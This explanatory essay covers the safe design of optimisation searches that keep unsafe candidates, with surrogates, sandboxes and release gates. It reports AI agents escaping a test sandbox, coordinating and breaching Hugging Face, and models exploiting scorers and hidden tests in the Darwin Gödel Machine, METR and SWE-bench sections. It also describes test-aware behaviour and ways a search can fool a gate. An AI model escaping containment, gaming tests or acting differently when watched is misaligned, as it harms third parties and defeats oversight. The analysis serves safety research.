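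Static checks become less reliable as programs become more complicated. A controller that calculates its commands from sensor readings may exceed the cap only for certain readings. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property. A practical checker therefore sometimes has to return "don't know", and a cautious company will not run those controllers. Under the death penalty, it would lose the harmless ones. If it keeps them as untested parents, some may have offspring that the checker can clear, but the search then needs some way to choose among the parents, because "don't know" does not measure the size of a violation.

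The company can't determine a controller's contact force from its program, so it finds out that a controller hits too hard only when the controller hits something. If the search gets from the slow reach to the fast swing through controllers that hit too hard, it has to run those controllers to measure them, and each run risks a harmful impact.

### Parents that nobody has tested

The company may be able to predict the force instead, using a *surrogate model*, a statistical model that estimates a candidate's score from earlier test results. Engineers use surrogates when each test takes a lot of time or money, such as a long simulation or a laboratory experiment. In *Un-evaluated Solutions May Be Valuable in Expensive Optimization*, Hao, Zhang and Zhou (2024) used a surrogate to choose untested candidates as parents.

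They wanted to fix a weakness in existing methods. A search with a surrogate may produce 50 offspring, test only the one with the best predicted score and discard the other 49. At most one member of the population then changes in each generation, so the next offspring closely resemble the last ones and the search can almost stand still. Their method works as follows:

1. Generate 50 candidates and test them all.
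2. Produce 50 offspring from the current parents.
3. Train the surrogate on the best candidates tested so far, and use it to predict the score of each offspring.
4. Test only the offspring with the best prediction.
5. Use the 50 best tested candidates as parents, together with the 25 offspring that have the best predictions.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the search has used 500 tests.

The first step leaves 450 tests, one per generation. The search therefore produces about 22,500 offspring and tests 2% of them.

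Hao and colleagues compared three versions of this method with six other algorithms on 15 mathematical functions, with 30 runs on each. On functions of 50 variables, their best version had an average rank of 2.53, the best of the nine. On functions of 20 variables, its average rank was 3.53, behind an algorithm called HEBO at 1.67.

The lead at 50 variables is weaker than it looks. The runner-up, an optimisation toolkit called BOT, did significantly better than their best version on seven functions and significantly worse on five. HEBO ran with a simpler surrogate at that size because its usual one needed too much computation. How the search produces offspring also matters, since the version built on an ordinary genetic algorithm came eighth of nine at 20 variables.

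Hao and colleagues tested the idea more directly by removing only the untested parents from the method. The search then did worse on the four functions they used for this comparison. Another variant used its 500 tests on all the candidates the surrogate had selected, and it also did worse than the full method. On these functions, then, untested candidates were useful as parents, and testing them first did not help enough to justify the tests it used.

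These functions had no constraints, and the purpose was to save computing time. The untested parents were the candidates with the best predicted scores, whereas a company worried about safety would leave the ones with a high predicted force untested. So the experiment supports breeding from untested candidates in general, but it doesn't show that a search can cross a dangerous region this way.

For the arm, the company could train a surrogate to predict contact force. The company would run only the controllers whose predicted force was well below *L* and let some of the others become parents untested. If about half of all controllers exceeded *L*, as in the Yuan run, about 225 of 450 unscreened tests would exceed it. If only 1% of the controllers that passed the screening exceeded *L*, four or five of 450 screened tests would.

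That 1% is an invented figure, and it could be hard to achieve. Hao and colleagues' method tests the search's most promising prediction in every generation, which soon reveals where the surrogate is wrong. A company that never runs controllers it expects to be violent would train its surrogate almost entirely on gentle ones. The predictions would be least reliable in the gap between the slow reach and the fast swing. When the search proposed a controller on the far side of that gap, the company would have to run it relying on a prediction about a kind of motion it had never measured, so it should do that with a dummy hand on the bench.

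### Where to run the rest

Candidates that have to run can do so in a simulator, on an isolated computer or in a supervised trial. Each setting limits a different kind of harm.

| Where candidates run | Harm it can contain | Harm that remains possible | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Injuries and damage to the arm | Candidates that can run code may affect the computer that hosts the simulator | Accuracy, wherever the simulated world differs from the real one |
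| Isolated computer | Damage to other computers and theft of their data | Anything that a flaw in the isolation lets through | Connections and outside software that some tasks need |
| Supervised trial | Harm that is slow and visible enough for someone to stop | Fast harm, and harm that nobody recognises in time | Speed, because people have to watch |

A controller that can only issue simulated motor commands can't cause physical harm. But a controller that stays within *L* in the simulator may exceed it on the floor, making the first real test dangerous. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that breaks a vase because its training included nothing like one. The simulator can also overestimate force. If the simulated hand is stiffer than a real one, a strict limit will remove controllers that would have been gentle in practice. Underestimating force can injure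 people, while overestimating it only loses discoveries, so a designer who has to guess should make the simulated hand too stiff.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest changing some of the physical constants, or rebuilding the scene in a different physics engine, as a fairly easy way to find out how far a result depends on its simulator. The company could vary the friction and the hand's stiffness and position, and keep only controllers whose force stays below *L* in every version. This can't reveal a mistake that all the versions share. If none of them includes a second person at the bench, every controller will be untested in that situation.

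Isolated computers matter when the candidates are programs that can do more than move an arm. A *sandbox* is an environment that restricts what a program can read, change or contact. It seldom blocks everything, because an agent that writes software may need to download other software or query a language model. Each permitted connection gives the program a possible way out, and a company can close them all only if the task doesn't need them.

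Supervision works best for slow processes. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to react, during which an arm moving at one metre per second travels 25 centimetres. Someone with a stop button can save a shelf from an arm that drifts towards it, but probably can't save a hand that is already close. Protecting the hand requires hardware that caps the force. Ecoffet and colleagues also warn that search with human input can be prohibitively expensive. They suggest studying whether models of human preferences could guide the search instead, but such a model would make errors of its own, as a surrogate does.

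Containment also has to work for far more candidates than a gate does, because a sandbox has to hold every candidate that runs, while a gate checks only the few that someone wants to release. Suppose each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape, independently of the others. Over 1,200 tests, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. To keep the overall chance below 1% over a million tests, the chance of an escape per test would have to be no more than about 1 in 100 million.

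### A self-modifying search that stayed inside

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the kind of search that needs a sandbox. Coding agents edited their own program, and each new agent then attempted a set of programming tasks. The search discarded agents that no longer worked or could no longer edit code. It kept all the others in an archive, where even those with low scores had some chance of being chosen as parents of new agents.

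The agent that started the search solved 20% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems, and the best agent after 80 rounds solved 50%. The score fell twice along the best agent's line of descent. A version of the search that kept no archive and always built on its latest working agent did worse. By containing the agents, the researchers could keep poor ones for later agents to build on, without having to predict which would be useful.

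Every agent ran in a sandbox with strict time limits and limited network access, and could not modify the host computer. The agents could edit only their own code, and the researchers monitored the scores and the edits. They found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. In a separate experiment on reducing false claims by language models, one agent scored highly without solving the problem, but it did not escape the sandbox.

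This search did not rely on an output gate to stay harmless. The researchers put none of the agents into real use, so a gate would have had nothing to check. But all of the agents ran code during the search, so one that damaged the host computer would have done so before anyone considered releasing it.

A clean record over runs of 80 agents is limited evidence, especially since the researchers could report only what their monitoring caught. Zhang and colleagues attribute the system's safety partly to the sandbox and partly to the limited abilities of language models at the time. The agents that edited the code ran on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a more capable model might have been harder for the same sandbox to contain.

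### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, more capable agents did escape from a test environment that was meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI was using it to measure how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents gained internet access from 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its dataset-processing servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

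OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity three days later and connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July.

A gate on release could not have prevented any of this. The model behind most of the activity was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so it would never have reached that gate. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. A sound decision to release it with those safeguards would give no assurance about what it does without them.

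The evaluation was also the kind of test a release gate depends on. OpenAI runs such tests before releasing models to find out which safeguards they need. It had switched some safeguards off for this one so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. A company that plans to check everything before release therefore has to contain the checking as well as the search. OpenAI also maintains that its production guardrails would have identified the incident as unsafe. If so, it already had a working detector but was not using it where the harm occurred.

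In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI systems, examined how the agents worked together. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 eventually took part in the activity against Hugging Face.

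A sandbox for a search must therefore isolate the runs from one another as well as from the outside. If 1,200 runs were separate and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping, the company should expect about one escape. But if the runs can share findings, the first escape can lead to hundreds more. The earlier calculation, which assumed independence, would then badly understate the damage, even if it gave the right chance of a first escape.

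The containment had been failing for weeks. By OpenAI's account, agents began leaving one another messages during training runs in May, and some reached the internet that month. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. People who supervise a search should agree on a rule for when to stop it before it starts, and they need the authority to apply that rule.

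Very hard tasks seem to have added to the pressure. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Some of that difference is to be expected, because an agent that has solved its task has less reason to ask for help. But OpenAI also found that agents rarely gave up, and that some tried riskier things as they put more effort into reasoning. A designer can reduce this pressure by removing tasks that have no permitted solution, and by letting agents report without penalty that they have not found one.

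Most of this account comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the training runs in May, the alert in June and most of the week before OpenAI discovered what was happening.

According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the investigators also had only a few days in OpenAI's offices, and METR's chief scientist said the AI models the investigators used for the analysis were often swayed by the agents' own reasoning. So there may have been more failures than anyone has reported. Containment clearly failed, though, because Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were involved.

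### Smaller incidents and simpler failures

Anthropic and Meta have also reported rogue agents, though on a smaller scale than OpenAI, according to The Indian Express.

If those agents did harm while their developers were still testing them, refusing to release them could at most have prevented further harm.

A sandbox can also fail simply because someone set it up wrongly and left a connection open. Before the search starts, the company can run a harmless program in the sandbox to confirm that the program can't reach anything outside. It should repeat this check whenever someone changes the sandbox. The check would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which found previously unknown flaws.

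The company needs several barriers to protect against unknown flaws. One lesson in OpenAI's report is that the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack should be independent. If two barriers each fail once in 1,000 tests and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million tests. If both rely on the same component, a single flaw in it can defeat them both, and the second barrier adds almost no protection. OpenAI has since announced stricter isolation and closer monitoring for its research systems.

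### The archive after the search

A search that harms nobody while it runs can still produce something dangerous, such as a design for a poison. Refusing to make the poison does not remove the danger, because someone else could use the design.

In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues explored how someone might misuse their software for proposing new drug molecules. The software normally steers away from molecules it predicts to be toxic, but they had it look for toxic ones instead. Within hours, it had proposed thousands, including known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of them, and pointed out afterwards that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them.

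An ordinary search for drugs could produce a list of this kind as a by-product if it kept forbidden candidates as stepping stones. The danger would depend partly on the method. FI-2Pop favours small violations, so its infeasible population would tend towards molecules that are only slightly too toxic. An archive that keeps the best example of every kind of molecule could include the worst poisons the search had found. Either way, someone could steal the list without going through the gate.

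Deleting the forbidden candidates when the search ends removes the list, but anyone with the software and its settings may be able to produce it again. An open-ended search has no end at which to delete them. Deletion also conflicts with oversight. Zhang and colleagues counted the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive as a safeguard because it let them trace every change and return to an earlier version. They planned to publish the complete record, except any components that give elevated access to a computer system. That is reasonable for coding agents of modest ability, but publishing the complete archive of a drug search could release the molecules its gate was meant to stop. The company running a drug search could instead keep the family tree and violation scores for review, and destroy the forbidden designs once it no longer needs them as parents.

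An archive of near-violations can also tempt its owner to relax the limit. The infeasible candidate at generation 236 of the Yuan run had a value of 4.470, where lower is better, about 2.4% better than the permitted optimum of 4.5796. It broke only one constraint, by about 5% (4.872 against a limit of 4.64). If *L* were 100 newtons, the equivalent for the arm would be a controller that pressed with 105 newtons and worked a little over 2% faster.

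Kimbrough and colleagues present this as a benefit. "Constraints may often be relaxed, for a price", they write, and the candidate shows how much one particular relaxation would improve the objective, here by about 0.47 for each unit the constraint is relaxed. They saw hundreds if not thousands of such opportunities in the data from this one run. If the constraint is a budget or a machine's capacity, a manager would want this information, because spending slightly more might bring in much more than it costs.

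The people who gain from relaxing a safety limit may not be the ones who get hurt. The archive would show the company how much speed it could gain from five more newtons, but not what those newtons would do to a worker's hand. After seeing several such candidates, the company might start to think of *L* as an arbitrary obstacle. It might even be one, if whoever set it added a generous margin without much evidence. But the company should settle that with evidence about injuries, and should not leave the decision to the people responsible for the arm's speed.

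The company can avoid much of the temptation by not recording how well forbidden controllers perform. FI-2Pop never uses those figures, so it works just as well without them. The simulator may produce the speed and the force in the same run, but the archive only needs to store the force for these controllers.

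## Measuring what a gate lets through

Suppose the search has finished without hurting anyone, and the company wants to install one of the controllers it found. The release test, or gate, now has to catch any fault that matters. Like any test, it makes mistakes, and the company can estimate how often by trying it on controllers whose faults are already known. The calculations below assume that the gate's results are never fed back into the search, because a search that adapts to them may produce controllers with faults that the gate misses.

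### What each kind of check establishes

Gates use five main kinds of check. The table ranks them by how much a pass establishes, starting with the strongest.

| Check | What a pass establishes | How an unsafe artifact can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The stated property holds for every input | The statement leaves out what matters, or the proof covers a different version |
| Exhaustive test | The artifact behaves correctly in every case on a complete list | The list leaves out something that varies in use |
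| Sampled test | The failure rate is probably below some figure in conditions like the tests | The failure is rare, or its conditions are missing from the sample |
| Measurement | A quantity had a certain value on one occasion, within the instrument's error | The reading is wrong, or the artifact changes with wear |
| Human review | A competent person looked and found nothing wrong | The reviewer overlooks the fault or can't follow the artifact |

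Exhaustive tests suit artifacts with few settings. If the arm has 50 starting positions, four kinds of part and three speeds, 600 runs cover every combination. But a program that reads two 32-bit sensor values has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing a billion of them per second would take 585 years.

The ranking compares checks of the same property, so a proof about motor commands does not outrank a measurement of contact force.

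### Checked and unchecked proofs

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Some have a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

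Reports differ on how many results had this check. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 of the 372 solved problems, or 34%, while Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives about 42% of the main results. OpenAI had promised to add more Lean proofs over time, which may explain the difference.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after publishing them. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), one sign error had invalidated an argument in the first and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this figure includes only problems already found. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable,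 according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about the proofs without a Lean check.

Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told reporters that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. OpenAI instead published everything with a warning. Unlike a mathematician with an unchecked proof, a worker at the bench cannot choose whether to rely on an unchecked controller.

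Holding back everything without a formal proof could create a lot of work, though. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalize, mainly because the proof used a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean.

The computer also checks only the Lean code, which may differ from the written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the expression equals 1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, and the code passed. The theorem is true, but the check did not support the argument they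 had submitted.

They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) says this is unlikely to be fatal. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, though a different one from the paper's, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

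The company could make the same mistake with the arm. Suppose an engineer rewrites a controller in a simpler language so that proof software can handle it. The proof covers only the rewritten controller, so the company should install that version rather than the original.

Results without a Lean proof depend on human review, which is slow and sometimes impossible. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through 30 of the manuscripts and found only seven relevant. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. He would have rejected it as a journal editor, but that would not have settled whether the result was true.

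### How the search affects what passes

The share of unsafe artifacts among those that pass depends on the gate's two error rates and on *p*, the share of submitted artifacts that are unsafe. The *false-pass rate* *e* is the share of unsafe artifacts that the gate lets through, and the *false-rejection rate* *d* is the share of safe artifacts that it rejects.

Out of everything submitted, a share *pe* is unsafe and passes, and a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) is safe and passes. The unsafe share among passed artifacts is therefore

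*pe* / (*pe* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)).

The table shows the results for a gate with *e* = 5% and *d* = 10%:

| Unsafe share submitted (*p*) | Unsafe artifacts that pass, per 1,000 submitted | Safe artifacts that pass, per 1,000 submitted | Unsafe share among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 891 | 0.06% |
| 10% | 5 | 810 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 25 | 450 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 45 | 90 | 33% |

In every row, the gate divides the odds that an artifact is unsafe by the same factor, (1 − *d*)/*e* = 18. If the odds start at 1 to 99, they fall to 1 to 1,782, but if they start at 9 to 1, they fall only to 1 to 2. When *p* = 90%, the company would have to cut the false-pass rate from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 18,000 to reach the 0.06% in the top row. A search that drifts into unsafe regions can therefore make an unchanged gate much less reliable.

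This happens only if the drift affects what people submit. More than half of the candidates in the Yuan run were infeasible, but the algorithm returned only its best feasible one. The company can likewise submit only controllers that stayed below *L* in the simulator. Then *p* is the share of those controllers that don't stay below *L* in reality, and it rises if the search moves towards motions that the simulator models badly.

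Some AI systems have submitted mostly wrong answers. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten previously unpublished research problems for AI systems to solve. The organisers tested models including GPT-5.2 Pro and got confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. If *p* were 80%, as in this test, 18% of the proofs that passed the gate in the table would be wrong. Ten problems are too few to estimate *p* reliably, and newer models may do better.

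The false-pass rate can also change with what the search submits. Suppose *L* is 100 newtons and the gauge's readings scatter around the true force in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 newtons. A controller that presses with 120 newtons will get a reading of 100 or less about once in 30,000 tests. One that presses with 110 newtons will pass about 2% of the time, and one at 101 newtons 42% of the time. A method such as FI-2Pop, which tends to crowd candidates near the limit, could therefore give the same gauge a much higher false-pass rate.

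The company could add a margin by passing only readings of 90 newtons or less. The 101-newton controller would then pass 1.4% of the time. But a permitted controller that presses with 95 newtons would fail 84% of the time, up from 16% without the margin.

### Repeated attempts

Even a small false-pass rate becomes a problem if enough unsafe artifacts reach the gate. With a false-pass rate *e* of 1% and independent errors, the gate rejects all of 100 unsafe artifacts with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so at least one passes with probability 63%. With 300 unsafe artifacts, that probability rises to 95%.

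The calculation is the same if an engineer submits one violent controller 100 times and the gauge's errors are independent. The company should therefore decide before the first test how many attempts it will allow, and record the failures as well as the pass.

It could also require every controller to pass two independent tests. The false-pass rate would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and the chance that any of 100 unsafe controllers got through would fall from 63% to 1%, but a false-rejection rate of 10% would rise to 19%. The second test would help much less if both tests left out the same conditions, such as a second person at the bench.

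### What a clean record shows

Suppose a controller completes 300 independent test handovers without exceeding *L*. If its true failure rate were 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure show with the same confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*, so showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 such trials.

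A 1% failure rate could still injure a lot of people. At 10 handovers a minute, the arm makes 4,800 in an eight-hour shift, and 48 of those would exceed the limit. Over 250 shifts a year, it makes 1.2 million. To show that it exceeds the limit less than once a year on average, the company would need about 3.6 million trials with no failures, which would take 250 days of round-the-clock testing at the same speed.

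The 95% figure also holds only if the company picked the controller before testing it. Suppose it instead tests 20 controllers, each with a 1% failure rate, on 300 handovers each, and installs one that never fails. There is a 63% chance that at least one of them will pass. The company should test the chosen controller again and use only the new results for the estimate.

The same arithmetic applies to the gate. If the company tests it on 300 controllers known to be violent and it rejects them all, its false-pass rate for controllers like those is probably below 1%. A search that keeps forbidden candidates will have plenty to test. But the company should choose ones that resemble what people are likely to submit, because testing 300 controllers at ten times the limit would reveal little about how the gate treats one at 101 newtons.

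### Tests that reject correct work

False rejections raise the unsafe share of passed artifacts because they remove safe ones. If half of all artifacts are unsafe and the gate passes 5% of those, increasing the share of safe artifacts it rejects from 10% to 60% raises the unsafe share of what passes from 5.3% to 11%.

Software tests can reject a lot of correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a widely used set of 500 programming problems taken from real repairs to open-source software. A model reads the description of a fault and writes a repair, which must pass hidden tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%).

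In 49 of the 138, the tests required particular details of the code, so they rejected many repairs that worked. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct repair with a different function name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for. In one case, the tests covered three faults but the description mentioned only one of them, so models often fixed that fault and still failed.

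The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed. But since 82 problems are flawed, at least 16% of all 500 must be flawed.

This is also evidence about human review, because the 500 problems had already been through a gate. Three software engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems to filter out those with faults like these. At least 16% of the problems they passed were still flawed. OpenAI needed a much larger effort to find this out, with at least six engineers examining each of the 138 problems and another team checking every fault they reported.

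If the gate wrongly rejects too many controllers, the company loses good ones, and its engineers may start to treat a failed test as a mistake and install the controller anyway. The company can look for false rejections by sending controllers with long safe records through the gate and investigating every rejection.

### When use differs from testing

OpenAI's audit also found that some passes were weak evidence of a model's ability. Every model it probed could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems, so all of them had been trained on at least some of the material. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter and wrote, "Hidden tests will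 check new behavior."

A new bug has no published fix for the model to remember, so the model may do worse in use than in the test. OpenAI recommended switching to another set of problems, SWE-bench Pro. The pass rate of leading models on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that set as well.

The false-pass rate and the limit from a clean record both apply only to conditions like those of the test. Suppose all 300 clean handovers involved one person, while 2% of handovers in daily use involve two. The tests put the failure rate with one person below 1%, but with two people it could be as high as 100%. The overall failure rate could then be almost 3% (0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 100%). Another 3,000 clean handovers with one person would lower only the first term.

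Engineers can often list most of the conditions a bracket will meet. This is much harder for an agent, because its own actions help determine what it meets next. An agent that edits software may change a file in an unusual way and then have to make its next decision in a situation that no test covered. Users also choose the agent's tasks, and some may look for requests that make it fail.

An agent may also be able to tell a test from real use. If it behaves well whenever it recognises a test and badly otherwise, it could pass three million trials and then fail on its first day of real use. The gate's false-pass rate for that fault would be 100%, whatever rate the company had measured on other artifacts.

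## Keeping the search from optimising against the gate

If the search uses the gate to choose which controllers to breed from, it will favour whatever passes, including violent controllers that the gate wrongly classifies as gentle. A company with a good gate will be tempted to use it this way because the search could waste fewer tests on controllers that hit too hard.

### How selection spreads a gate's mistakes

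Suppose the gate measures force in the same fifty positions every time. Most violent controllers hit too hard in at least one of them and fail, but a few happen to brake in all fifty and swing hard everywhere else. At first, the gate passes one of these for every 100 gentle controllers. They are a little faster than the gentle ones because they brake less often. Suppose they therefore leave 10% more offspring in each generation, and the offspring inherit the fault.

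| Generation | Violent share of the controllers that pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 2.5% |
| 25 | 10% |
| 50 | 54% |
| 100 | 99% |

Although the gate stays the same throughout the search, a false-pass rate the company measured at the start would be useless by generation 50, because the violent controllers that remain are the ones the gate can't catch.

Selection can make wrong passes more common only if offspring inherit whatever caused them. If a controller presses with 105 newtons and the gauge's errors have a standard deviation of 5, it gets a reading of 100 or less in about 16% of tests, and its offspring are no more likely to get one. But a controller that brakes only in the fifty test positions passes every time, and so will most of its offspring.

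The benefit of feedback is that the search produces fewer unsafe candidates. Suppose it reduces the unsafe share of submitted controllers from 50% to 20%. The odds that a controller is unsafe fall from 1:1 to 1:4, so the unsafe share of controllers that pass the gate also falls if the gate's false-pass rate rises less than fourfold. If that rate rises from 5% to 10%, the unsafe share of controllers that pass falls from 5.3% to 2.7%. If it rises to 40%, the unsafe share climbs to 10%.

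In some runs of their permission experiments, Zhang and colleagues also used the updated tests to choose the parents, and this feedback did no visible harm. But those runs lasted only six generations and used tests that the researchers assumed were correct. A longer search with a flawed test could turn out differently.

A gate that returns more information can also be easier to optimise against. Suppose a controller needs three separate changes to hide its force from the sensor, and each one lowers the reading a little. If the gate returns the readings, the search can keep the changes one at a time, which takes about 97 tries with the probabilities of the three-bit example. If the gate returns only "pass" or "fail" and the search keeps only changes that improve the verdict, it has to make all three at once, which takes about 19,100 tries.

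### Crowding at the limit

FI-2Pop has this kind of feedback built in, because it selects infeasible candidates on the violation measure alone. If the company's force gauge supplies that measure, the algorithm selects for low readings. In the Yuan run, the average violation fell from 0.28 to 0.013, and in one late generation it was about 0.000003. Kimbrough and colleagues found that as the two populations drew together, the infeasible one moved more than the feasible one.

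The crowding did no harm in Yuan because the computer calculates each constraint from a formula, so it correctly labels even a candidate that exceeds a limit by three millionths. When a sensor measures the force, offspring can cross the boundary either by being gentler than their parents or by striking the dummy hand just beside the sensor. The algorithm moves both kinds into the feasible population.

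Ordinary measurement error also matters much more at the boundary. Take the same gauge, with *L* at 100 newtons, and suppose that the controllers' true forces are spread evenly over a wide range. A controller with a reading of exactly 100 is then as likely to be above the limit as below it. The risk falls quickly for lower readings:

| Reading | Chance that the true force is above 100 newtons |
|---|---|
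| 100 | 50% |
| 95 | 16% |
| 90 | 2.3% |
| 85 | 0.1% |

If the true forces ranged evenly from 0 to 200 newtons, only about 2% of all the controllers that passed would be over the limit. That figure could mislead a company that is searching for speed. Fast controllers tend to hit harder, so the search will probably deliver one with a reading just under 100 newtons, where the risk of being over the limit is close to 50%.

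Setting the limit on readings at 90, a margin of two standard deviations, cuts the risk for a controller right at that limit to about 2%. It's best to use the lower limit inside the search as well, so that candidates gather around 90 instead of 100. The 2% figure still assumes that the controllers' true forces are evenly spread. If the search produced three times as many controllers just above 100 newtons as just below, 75% of those with a reading of 100 would actually exceed 100 newtons, as would 6.5% of those with a reading of 90.

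The margin reduces the arm's speed. In the Yuan run, exceeding one constraint by 5% improved the objective by about 2.4%. If the arm behaved similarly, and tightening the limit worsened the objective as much as loosening it improved it, a 10% margin would make the best controller roughly 5% slower. This estimate is rough because it comes from one constraint in one run.

Selecting from many candidates can also defeat a margin. Suppose the search measures 1,000 controllers that all press with 105 newtons and keeps the one with the lowest reading. Each has about a 1 in 740 chance of a reading of 90 or less, so there is a 74% chance that at least one gets such a reading. If that controller were measured again, the new reading would almost certainly be above 90. Neither the margin nor the new measurement helps with a controller that strikes beside the sensor, since its reading might be 60 every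 time.

### Systems that exploit their scorers

Recent AI systems, including one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, have found flaws in the programs that score them. In June 2026, a much more capable model exploited its tests so often that the testers could not say how capable it was.

METR (2026) wanted to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

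METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model used intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. In another, it got hold of hidden code that gave the expected answer.

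The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting them as failures may underrate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. METR thought GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend instead of these figures.

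This doesn't show that selection against a scorer caused the cheating. METR did not trace its origin, and noted that prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat. But the result is a warning for a company that relies on scores. If nobody had looked at how the model reached its answers, the cheating would have counted as success and the estimate would have been at least 24 times higher than under METR's usual rule.

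### The non-adversarial principle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, would object to the whole arrangement. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* sets out his rule that the design of an advanced AI should never bring it into conflict with its human operators. Under this rule, nobody should run a search for ways to hurt people, even if they expect a safeguard to hold.

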